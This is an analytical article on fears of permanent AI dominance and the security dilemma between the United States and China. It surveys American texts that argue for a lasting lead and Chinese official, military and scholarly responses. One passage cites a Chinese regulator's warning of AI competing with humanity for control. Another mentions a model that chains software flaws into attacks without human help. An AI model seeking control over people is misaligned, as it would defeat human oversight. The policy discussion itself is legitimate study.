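# Fear of permanent AI dominance and the security dilemma between the United States and China

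## The American case for a lasting AI lead, and its mirror image

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since about 2024, many American officials, company heads and writers have made the democratic lead case, the argument that the United States and its democratic allies must gain and keep an AI lead over China, mainly to prevent lock-in. Lock-in means that one actor's rule or values become so entrenched that they are almost impossible to reverse. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, who might refuse an order. If machines did that work, an authoritarian government might hold on to power permanently, at home and perhaps abroad. The main policy for keeping the lead so far has been export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

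The same plan can look from Beijing like a bid for permanent American dominance, and some of its supporters describe it in nearly those words. President Trump writes in his epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that it is a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that a strategy known publicly as the "entente" is called "hegemony" or "crush China" in private. Tegmark opposes the strategy and doesn't name the people who use these terms, so his report is weak evidence of what anyone intends.

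If each government mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to dominate, the two may push each other into the contest both say they fear. Another, simpler explanation of Chinese behaviour is that China wants powerful AI for its own reasons and would compete just as hard whatever Americans said.

### Concepts from the Cold War

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that both end up worse off. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict, as long as neither can know the other's intentions and the means of defence can also be used for attack.

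Robert Jervis, another political scientist, set out in the 1970s two rival accounts of how hostility between states grows. In the spiral model, states that mainly want safety mistake each other's defensive steps for aggression and arm in response, which confirms each other's suspicions. In the deterrence model, the rival has aggressive aims, and restraint encourages it to press on. The two models imply opposite policies, reassurance in a spiral and a show of strength against an aggressor, and each policy makes the other situation worse. From the outside, policymakers see much the same thing in both situations, because the rival is building up in each.

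The deterrence model has a reasonable logic. *Grand Strategy* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, starts from the premise that no state can know another's intentions, so security ultimately depends on power. The Roman maxim that those who want peace should prepare for war follows from this reasoning. *Grand Strategy* also warns that the insight is accurate but can mislead when taken alone.

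AI sharpens the security dilemma because some people expect it to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If superintelligence confers such an advantage, coming second may be a catastrophe, and each side has to worry about a loss it could not reverse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the mere possibility of this advantage could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race, whether or not the advantage is real.

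In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that starts out false but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. By this definition, American fear of an all-out Chinese drive for superintelligence would be self-fulfilling only if it led to a drive that China would not otherwise have made.

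The other idea is the mirror image. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked with the people he met. In a 1961 article, he reported that their picture of America was oddly similar to the American picture of them. Each side thought the other was the aggressor. Each also thought the other's government exploited and deceived its people, was not really supported by most of them, could not be trusted, and followed a policy that verged on madness. Because Bronfenbrenner's finding concerned perceptions, it leaves open who is right. Two mirrored fears may both be mistaken, or one may be sound.

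### Five American texts

Anyone in Beijing can go online and read much of what Americans intend. Five texts published between June 2024 and May 2026 contain most of the American argument for a lasting AI lead. They differ in authority, since only one is government policy. Another is advice to Congress, and the other three come from a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, the chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, and Anthropic itself.

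Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. Axios summarised it for a wider readership in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), including its prediction that superintelligence would become America's most important national defence project. The chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, depends on an estimate of how much military advantage a technological lead provides. Aschenbrenner notes that in the Gulf War of 1991 the American-led coalition was about 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and suffered 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He expects automated researchers to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of one to three years would give as much military advantage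 as a lead of decades did in 1991.

Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance". He argues that the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them, with sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones and far better missile defence. If AI improves fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. This is the boldest step in the chapter and probably the weakest. As Rendall and colleagues point out, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if a superintelligence planned it, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Aschenbrenner partly agrees about espionage. He thinks that security at American laboratories is so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, and that China could also build good enough chips and outbuild the United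 States in electric power.

He fears that a Chinese victory would bring complete lock-in, with robotic police and soldiers obeying one leader, AI systems assessing every citizen for dissent, and nobody left to stage a coup. He does not claim to know the right values, but he trusts democracy because it can correct its errors. He wants a lead of "say 2 years", enough to get through the arrival of superintelligence with some room for caution. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for joining a nonproliferation regime. He hopes that this offer would also prevent a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western effort. His model is the nuclear order, which he says American military power ultimately underwrote. The guarantee is in tension with a remark from an interview,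 quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), that "whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives" is among the things at stake.

Four months later, Dario Amodei gave the case for a democratic lead its best-known form in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about curing disease and poverty. His "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND, is for a coalition of democracies to seek a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition secures its own supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick, and offers a carrot, a share in the benefits of AI for every country that supports its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated, until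 they are better off giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive the same benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe.

Amodei does not quantify the advantage. He writes that it may be "even just a temporary one", but also that the democracies may be able to turn it into "a durable advantage". That could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. The entente passage does not name China, but most readers will assume that China is the adversary that needs imported chips.

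The offer is also narrower than Aschenbrenner's, because Amodei does not promise anyone noninterference. He hopes democracies will find ways to deliver information and AI services that autocracies cannot block, and he imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević, in their pocket. He says propaganda is probably unnecessary and that he would only counter attacks and unblock the flow of information. A government that depends on controlling information may see little difference. He calls these ideas his current guess, and in September 2026 he published another essay in favour of pacing frontier AI work. A writer in Current Affairs has complained that he reduces the world to good democracies stopping bad autocracies.

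In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it, unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It says Congress should give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and funds for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and should have the secretary of defense assign the project a "DX" rating, the top priority in military procurement. The goal is "U.S. AGI leadership", but the recommendation doesn't specify how large the lead should be or how long it should last, and it makes no offer to China. Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners ask for a task force to limit China's "access to and development of" technologies that threaten American security.

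The commissioners' reasons have more to do with ordinary great-power rivalry than with lock-in. They write that China aims to displace the United States as the leading global power, and that its talk of a multipolar world hides a plan to weaken and constrain the democracies. They did not think the United States was safely ahead. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Axios interviewed two of the commissioners for *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) and found broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China but little for regulating AI. The commissioners' programme was only advice, but its comparison with the atomic bomb spread widely.

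The Trump administration's Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. Asia Times quotes its opening statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits, and that America and its allies must win this race as America won the space race. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, notes that the administration treats such dominance as a foundation of national security. Neither the president's epigraph nor the opening specifies the size of the lead, and the word "maintain" in the epigraph suggests that it has no planned end. The benefits described in these passages go to the United States and its allies, with none offered to China. The Asia Times writer read the plan as a vision of a world controlled by all-knowing American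 technology. Trump's position has not changed since. Rendall and colleagues quote him in September 2026 as saying that America leads China and all others "and will continue to do so".

The most detailed of the five is Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on May 14, 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that Trump was visiting China that week and Congress was debating chip controls. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient and that Chinese laboratories keep up in two ways. They get access to American chips through smuggling or by renting data centres abroad, and they practise distillation, training their models on the outputs of better ones, which they access through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If Washington closes both routes, Anthropic says,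 it may be possible "to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". China waits until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American laboratories release in 2028, and Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". In the bad scenario, Chinese models trail by a few months, Beijing puts them to use faster than its rivals do, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic says its aim is a "safe, near-term lead", which it describes as a precondition for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. It says that it respects the Chinese people and that its concern is with the CCP. In the good scenario, China can expect dialogue on AI safety, which Anthropic thinks a large American lead would make easier. China can also expect pressure,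 because the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The scenario includes nothing like Aschenbrenner's noninterference or Amodei's share of the benefits.

### A lead, dominance and permanence

These texts conflate a temporary lead, dominance and permanence. A temporary lead is the gap in months between the best American model and the best Chinese one. Dominance means that one side can impose its will and the other cannot resist. Permanence means that this dominance does not end. A country can have a lead without being dominant, or be dominant only for a time. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, a lead of great military importance, but this did not give it command over the Soviet Union, and the lead did not last.

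The claim that a lead in AI will bring dominance assumes that AI very quickly turns a head start into military power. Aschenbrenner argues for this assumption at length, and his whole chapter depends on it. The claim that dominance will be permanent also assumes either that the leader uses its power to keep others from catching up or that being ahead helps it advance faster. Amodei hopes for something like the first, in which adversaries eventually agree to stop competing. Anthropic argues for the second, saying that more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. As a result, it argues, an advantage in chips compounds "into a durable lead in AI itself".

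Anthropic's paper is ambiguous about whether the American lead would be permanent. It rejects the word "race", which suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and predicts an "ongoing contest for advantage". The goal is to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is modest compared with the entrenched authoritarian rule the paper warns of from the CCP, and "lock in" may mean little more than "secure". But the paper also describes a cycle in which the lead strengthens the coalition and the coalition strengthens the lead, and it calls the resulting American advantage "overwhelming". A lead that reinforces itself and grows every year would be permanent in effect.

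Aschenbrenner's plan has America start bargaining once it has won enough. An endless contest never reaches that point, so a Chinese official might reasonably ask how far behind China would have to fall before Washington eased its controls. None of the five texts contains an answer.

Wherever China is offered terms, the democracies gain the advantage first, and China then accepts terms it can no longer refuse. This looks like a clear case of what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself now not to exploit power it will hold later. Aschenbrenner may be entirely sincere about noninterference, but he would still be asking Beijing to trust future American presidents.

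The American case can also be made from China's side. Aschenbrenner writes that months of delay on AGI could leave a country permanently behind, an argument that applies to any country. The Commission wants a crash programme because a hostile power seeks to displace the United States, and a Chinese planner could ask for one on the grounds that a hostile power seeks unchallenged dominance. Anthropic asks its readers to imagine that a Chinese laboratory had been first to build Claude Mythos Preview, its own model that can find software flaws and chain them into attacks without human help. China actually faced a rival that had built the model first, and Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared his country to a swordsman facing a Gatling gun.

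Defenders of an American lead reply that the two cases are alike only in form. They argue that a government that must face elections, courts and a free press is less likely to lock in its power than one that has abolished its leader's term limits, and Anthropic can point to the CCP's existing use of facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang. They may well be right, but this does not ease the security dilemma, because Beijing's estimate of what American power would do to the CCP drives the dilemma, and by the defenders' own account the CCP has reason to be afraid.

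### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper, Jeffrey Ding replied in his newsletter, ChinAI. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who has written a book on how new technologies change the balance between great powers. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded. He compares them to religious dogma throughout, which makes the company's position sound a little sillier than it is. Two of his objections apply to the whole case for a democratic lead.

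One disagreement is about speed. Anthropic writes that a government with a new military capability could field it "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which eventually affect nearly every industry, and says they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through striking new weapons. He also cites a recent OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what it had produced. An army or a national economy would have to reorganise far more than three engineers did.

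Ding makes a similar point about China. Anthropic fears that China would put near-equal models to use faster than America, but cloud computing suggests otherwise. China has strong providers, yet the share of its businesses that use the cloud is half the American share. Whether export controls make sense also depends on how fast AI spreads. Ding believes that the controls push China to develop its own high-end chips and to build supply chains that future controls cannot reach. That may be an acceptable drawback if the next two years are decisive. But if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to recover and the United States has used its leverage early.

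His other main objection is that Anthropic describes only two futures, democratic leadership or authoritarian triumph. He accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern and has written about it for years. But he doubts that repression would take root around the world just because China kept pace in AI. He suspects that Anthropic is making the reverse of a mistake from the 1990s, when many people expected the internet to make countries democratic. American and Chinese AI are also not separate systems that the world must choose between. For example, Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot.

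Anthropic can fairly say that its two futures are hypothetical scenarios meant to show what policy might change, not a complete list. But in the paper it also states without qualification that "either democracies or authoritarian regimes" will shape the values of the AI era, which is the binary Ding objects to. It presents a mixed outcome, in which both countries have strong AI and neither can dictate to the other, only as the dangerous scenario.

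The defenders' case is stronger on speed. A reader who had learned a good deal from Ding's book commented beneath the piece that it did not take seriously the prospect of massive improvement within a short time and, apart from one sentence, dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself, which electricity could not do. Some effects also need no reorganisation of society. Anthropic reports that Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Small teams that already work in software, including hackers and AI laboratories as well as browser makers, can adopt a new model quickly. Ding instead sees the Firefox episode as a sign that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well protected.

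He also mocks the company's dates, since Amodei wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and the new paper focuses on 2028. The discrepancy is smaller than he suggests, because Anthropic expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which fits the earlier forecast. Expert opinion doesn't firmly support either side. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that forecast timelines have shortened quickly since then and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

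So Ding and Anthropic disagree mainly about timelines. If Ding is right, no country is about to gain a decisive advantage, and the fear is premature in both Washington and Beijing. If Anthropic is right, a lead of a year or two could soon matter a great deal. That is the best argument for the American case, and it also gives China its best reason to fear an American lead, though neither Ding nor Anthropic spells this out.

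Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that American frontier models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates necessarily uncertain. It also cited an analysis that put Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese laboratories can use more computing power than Huawei produces because, according to Anthropic, they also train on smuggled and rented American chips. Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls when it published these figures.

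## How Chinese officials and strategists read the American case

When Chinese officials describe American aims in AI, they mostly complain that Washington is trying to hold China back. Some add that foreign AI endangers the Communist Party's rule, and strategists worry about China's nuclear deterrent. Very few write that the United States wants permanent dominance, although one would expect a reader of Aschenbrenner to fear this.

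### Who speaks for the state

China has one ruling party and a censored press, so the weight of a statement depends heavily on who makes it. Leaders' speeches and articles in Party journals come closest to policy, because lower officials have to follow them. Statements by ministers and ministries come next. They speak for the government, but their views reflect their responsibilities, and a minister of state security is responsible for finding threats. Officers and military academies write about one part of policy, often for one another, and do not state the official position. University and think-tank scholars have more room to disagree. A few advise ministries, and state grants pay for much of their research, but a professor's article represents only the professor's own view. Commentators in state media and on television are the weakest evidence, because their job is to persuade an audience.

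This order ranks the sources by authority. The less authoritative sources tend to be more candid, because drafters weigh every phrase of a leader's speech, while an engineer writing in a defence journal can say plainly that China is behind. A fear is most likely to be real if both leaders and specialists express it.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, told the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He accused Washington of militarising AI, and suggested that China's open-source models and its control of rare earths could get in the way. Gao is a commentator, not an official, and the warning was his own, although *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), which relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post, has a headline about China warning the United States. Zhang's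 language in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion piece from the website of the nationalist Global Times, is less colourful and closer to that of officials. Zhang accuses unnamed Western countries of politicising technology and trying to use AI to contain the development of others.

### Party leaders and ministers

Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes him asking how people should live with machines that have begun to think, and how governance can keep up. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint (2026), Xi also said AI should always remain under human control. He then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others".

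The reporters took this as a veiled jab at American chip controls, and they were surely right. Xi objects to America making itself safer at other countries' expense, which is close to what Herz meant by a security dilemma. He does not name the United States in these lines or accuse it of wanting to rule anyone.

Within China, Xi talks about dependence. In April 2025 he led a study session of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he told them to uphold "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI and to make full use of the state's ability to mobilise resources across the country. A government that has to buy its best chips from a rival would want self-reliance even if the rival had no plan to dominate it.

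In May 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* by Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research institute for information technology. Yu (2026) treats AI as essential for "winning strategic initiative" and for the rejuvenation of the nation. Guangming Daily (2026) uses the same vocabulary in *加强新兴领域国家安全能力建设*, saying that whoever gets ahead in emerging technology wins the strategic initiative. A country with the initiative can act while the other side has to respond. This is a much milder idea than lock-in, because a country can win the initiative, lose it and win it back.

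Yu also thinks that leads in AI are short. He writes that since 2024 the time between versions of the top models has shrunk from months to weeks, and that leading Chinese firms can often match and overtake a key technology within one or two versions. Anthropic, by contrast, expects rapid progress to widen the leader's advantage. Yu may be encouraging his readers as much as informing them, but this part of his article clearly implies that a country that falls behind in AI can catch up.

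The darkest official account comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He wrote in *Qiushi* in April 2026 that military AI was becoming a key front in the technological rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). In September he published a longer article in the magazine China Cybersecurity, and the financial news site JRJ (金融界), in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), reproduced his list of six risks:

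- Hostile forces use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to attack China's political system and ideology.
- AI makes hacking far easier. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as markers of the change.
- Foreign intelligence services collect more secrets, and careless Chinese users give data away to foreign AI products.
- "Relevant countries" monopolise the technology. In the name of national security they blacklist companies, restrict exports, control standards and build closed systems.
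- Opaque algorithms and misuse of data disturb social order faster than the law can adapt.
- AI is transforming warfare, as it did in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen's complaint about monopoly refers to the American lead and American export controls, though he doesn't name the country there. He ranks it fourth and puts the safety of the political system first. His remedies follow the same order. The Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網), in *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, reports that he starts with the leadership of the Party, including its control of the internet and of data. Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报), in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*, reports that he later calls for more research on chips, software frameworks and other core technologies.

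The Chinese government had this fear about its political system before any of the five American texts appeared. Its Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023), posted by the official account 网信中国, opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion or to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. A longer extract on 安全内参, a Chinese security news site, adds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system. A Chinese official could easily see Amodei's proposal, made a year later, to put an AI version of Popović in everyone's pocket as the interference that the Initiative opposes.

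### The military literature

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, examines 140 Chinese articles on the military use of AI, published from 1988 to 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 characters. Zeng found them by searching the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest academic database, for titles containing both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事). The writers were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, most of them at military institutes, universities and companies. Zeng reviewed every article, then used a Chinese text-analysis program to count words and identify which appeared next to "USA".

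Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States. Excluding three words that every article on this subject contains, Zeng finds "USA" among the 20 most frequent words in the collection. It appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. The words near it mostly concern the American military, American research, and what the United States "publishes" or "proposes", so the writers were evidently reading American policy papers closely.

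The earliest of the 140 articles, from 1988, was about computer systems that help commanders make decisions, and its author already wanted China to feel some urgency because the Americans were moving fast. Few others followed until 2015. Interest then grew quickly after several American announcements and successes. In late 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel introduced the Third Offset Strategy, which many Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to keep a military advantage over China and Russia. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The White House also published two reports on AI that year, and many Chinese strategists concluded that AI was now part of American national strategy. The most cited and most downloaded article is about AlphaGo and its military potential.

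Wang Li, an engineer at a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers, above all the United States, were trying to widen the gap with potential opponents, a typical Chinese reading of American aims. He warned that "being backward means being under the control of others".

Zeng finds much admiration as well as anxiety among Chinese officers. They measure themselves against the United States as a rival, but they also treat it as a model and copy its ideas, plans and even terminology. They write about catching up and say little about overtaking. Some think China also trails Israel and Russia in practical applications. Meanwhile, many Americans were claiming that China had already won the AI race. This resembles the mirror image Bronfenbrenner described, since many people on each side were convinced that the other was ahead.

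The articles are all public, so they omit secret assessments, and Zeng says they do not represent the military's official stance. He also notes that people who write about military AI usually believe in it. His word counts show how much attention the writers paid to the United States, but not what they thought it wanted. For that he relies on quotations he chose. The sample also ends in 2022, before the American case for a lasting lead took its present form, so the writers were reacting to American military planning and American success. Chinese officers were already anxious in 2016, largely because of what Americans had built, so the rhetoric of recent years does not fully explain Chinese anxiety.

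### Scholars on American aims

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, applies Herz's concept of the security dilemma directly to the competition in AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025). She lists the Action Plan's language about winning the race, the export controls, the screening of investments and the blacklisting of Chinese firms, and she writes that China views them as attempts to contain its AI, preserve American hegemony and deny it a legitimate right to progress. She makes the charge of hegemony even though the essay is a friendly reply to another scholar in which she asks both countries to rebuild trust.

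In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, a 2026 Guancha.cn interview, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes how American aims have changed. The first Trump administration tried to keep technology away from particular firms, such as Huawei. The Biden administration targeted the whole process by which China could produce frontier AI, including chip design, manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory. She thinks the second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards, and that the contest is now for "dominance over the global AI ecosystem".

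Cai sees the Americans as several actors with different priorities. Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to China, Meta favours open models, and Anthropic, as she understands it, puts America's strategic advantage ahead of short-term revenue. They disagree about how to compete and how much to sacrifice, but in her view they all accept that China is the main competitor. This is a fair summary of the American debate.

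Di Dongsheng of Renmin University has regular exchanges with officials at the foreign ministry and the state planning commission, which gives his views some weight. In *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay, he argues that Americans hope to beat China by being first to the "singularity", the point at which AI reaches superhuman ability. He describes what they expect to happen next as a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilisation crushing a less advanced one. This is as close as he comes to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He also accuses Washington of trying to choke China's development with chip controls, and says the attempt has failed.

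Chinese readers have mostly understood the American position on containment, since Amodei and Anthropic openly want to keep advanced chips from China. The two sides disagree about the motive, and so about whether the restrictions are defensive. Americans say that they restrict China for the sake of national security, while Chen says that they do it in the name of national security.

### The nuclear deterrent

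For specialists in strategy, the greatest danger is that China might lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that Washington is building AI into its arsenal and letting it spread from conventional to nuclear weapons to keep its military superiority and hegemony. In the Chinese edition, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, they warn that this could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike and start an arms race. They want China to greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces and promote international rules. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, Liu and Li (2024) think American military strategy aims at victory in great-power competition. They too expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, because it spreads easily and its use is hard to trace.

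Liu Chong, who directs the centre for technology and strategy at a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has also written about American military AI. His *铁肩担道义，解决真问题* (2026) opens with the Pentagon's plan to become an "AI-first" fighting force and its agreements with leading American technology companies.

Qi Haotian of Peking University explains the nuclear problem more fully in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), which also appears in a collection from Xiao's centre, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He writes that better sensors and weapons might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel that it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

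Qi also describes a wider arms race in military AI, in which each country fears falling behind and invests more, so that both may "win the race but lose security". He writes that this "is not simply a 'security dilemma'", since both countries hope new technology will change the status quo in their favour rather than merely preserve it. He did not have to concede this about his own country, and the concession supports the simpler explanation of Chinese behaviour, that China would compete hard whatever Americans said.

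Not all Chinese experts fear that AI will undermine nuclear stability. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia and Wang (2020) described the AI of the time as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They expected it to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without disturbing the stability that rests on nuclear weapons. They wrote before large language models became widely known, so their views may have changed.

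### Doubts about superintelligence

Di believes the Americans are deceiving themselves. He writes that AI may keep getting closer to the singularity without ever reaching it, and that the hope of superintelligence may be little more than a comfort to American companies facing Chinese competition. He compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble and expects it to burst by 2030, when China's current five-year plan ends. He thinks China is more sensible to train AI for particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals, as one would train a skilled craftsman. Despite his scepticism, he wants China to capture foreign markets for its own AI, at a loss if necessary.

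Lu Chuanying of Tongji University is more cautious. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he says that nobody knows which technical path leads to AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society. He notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu calls both countries' choices rational. In his account, the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal and tries to stay a generation ahead, while China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy.

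Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, criticize the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons behind the call for a new Manhattan Project. They say it exaggerates the similarity between two technologies that differ in nature and in how they affect the world. They also say it encourages people to see the United States and China as the two sides of a new Cold War and to forget everyone else. In an academic article, *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, Cai says that shared supply chains, shared risks and cooperation among researchers make outright confrontation unlikely. She calls the result "symbiotic competition".

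The military has sceptics too. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two writers in Zeng's sample, warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and a lot of imagination could do the armed forces more harm than good. Zeng found few others who agreed.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may resent American chip controls, but has no reason to fear that a superintelligence will put China under American rule.

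Other people in China take the prospect more seriously. Yu writes in *Qiushi* that AI is moving towards "self-evolution" and already exceeds human ability in some fields. In a 2025 framework quoted by Mint, the cyberspace regulator warned of sudden leaps in intelligence and of AI competing with humanity for control. The regulator was worried about the machines themselves, not about who owns them. In July 2026 Tang Jie, co-founder of the AI company Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on systems that improve themselves. But some engineers at China's top laboratories regard an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem, and researchers there say they still trail the Americans by months or more. A researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that attitudes differ because people in American laboratories may be seeing more dangerous things.

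### How often permanence appears

The clearest statement that China might fall behind for good comes from Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University. Hu co-wrote the popular article on AlphaGo, and Zeng quotes another article he published in 2016. Hu compares three stages of military modernisation. A country that mechanises late can buy newer equipment. One that adopts information technology late needs more time but can gradually close the gap. With AI, he thinks, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first.

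Hu fears permanent inferiority, but his fear has little to do with the American case. He worries that China will lose a war before it is ready, and he does not say that the United States wants to entrench its rule. He also wrote eight years before Aschenbrenner.

Only one of these writers and officials describes a gap that might never close, and none attributes to Washington a plan for irreversible rule. Xi speaks of overstretched security and Chen of monopoly, while Yu wants the initiative. Xiao, and Ding and Jiang, come closer when they accuse the United States of trying to preserve its hegemony, which implies that it wants its hegemony to last but also that it could lose it. Wang describes being under the control of others without indicating how long that would continue. When Gao says "never", he is talking about what China will allow.

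The idea that Beijing fears permanent subordination is therefore mostly an inference by outsiders. Rendall and colleagues reason from what any state would fear if a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is sensible, and silence in the Chinese press is weak evidence against it, because an official can hardly write that the Party might lose forever. But military authors were free to admit that China was backward, and Hu's remark is unusual even among them. Many Chinese writers may not believe that AI can make anyone's rule permanent.

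What could calm Beijing depends on what worries it. Looser chip controls would partly answer a complaint about containment, but they would not reassure a minister who fears that foreign AI will turn citizens against the Party. A government that really feared permanent subordination might accept nothing less than parity in AI.

### Propaganda or belief

The Chinese government can benefit from complaining about containment even if it isn't afraid of it. The complaint embarrasses Washington, gives other countries a reason to side with China and supports the case for lifting export controls. It can also justify spending on AI and tighter Party control at home. The foreign ministry had an obvious interest in dismissing American calls to slow down AI as "fearmongering", as its spokesman did in September 2026.

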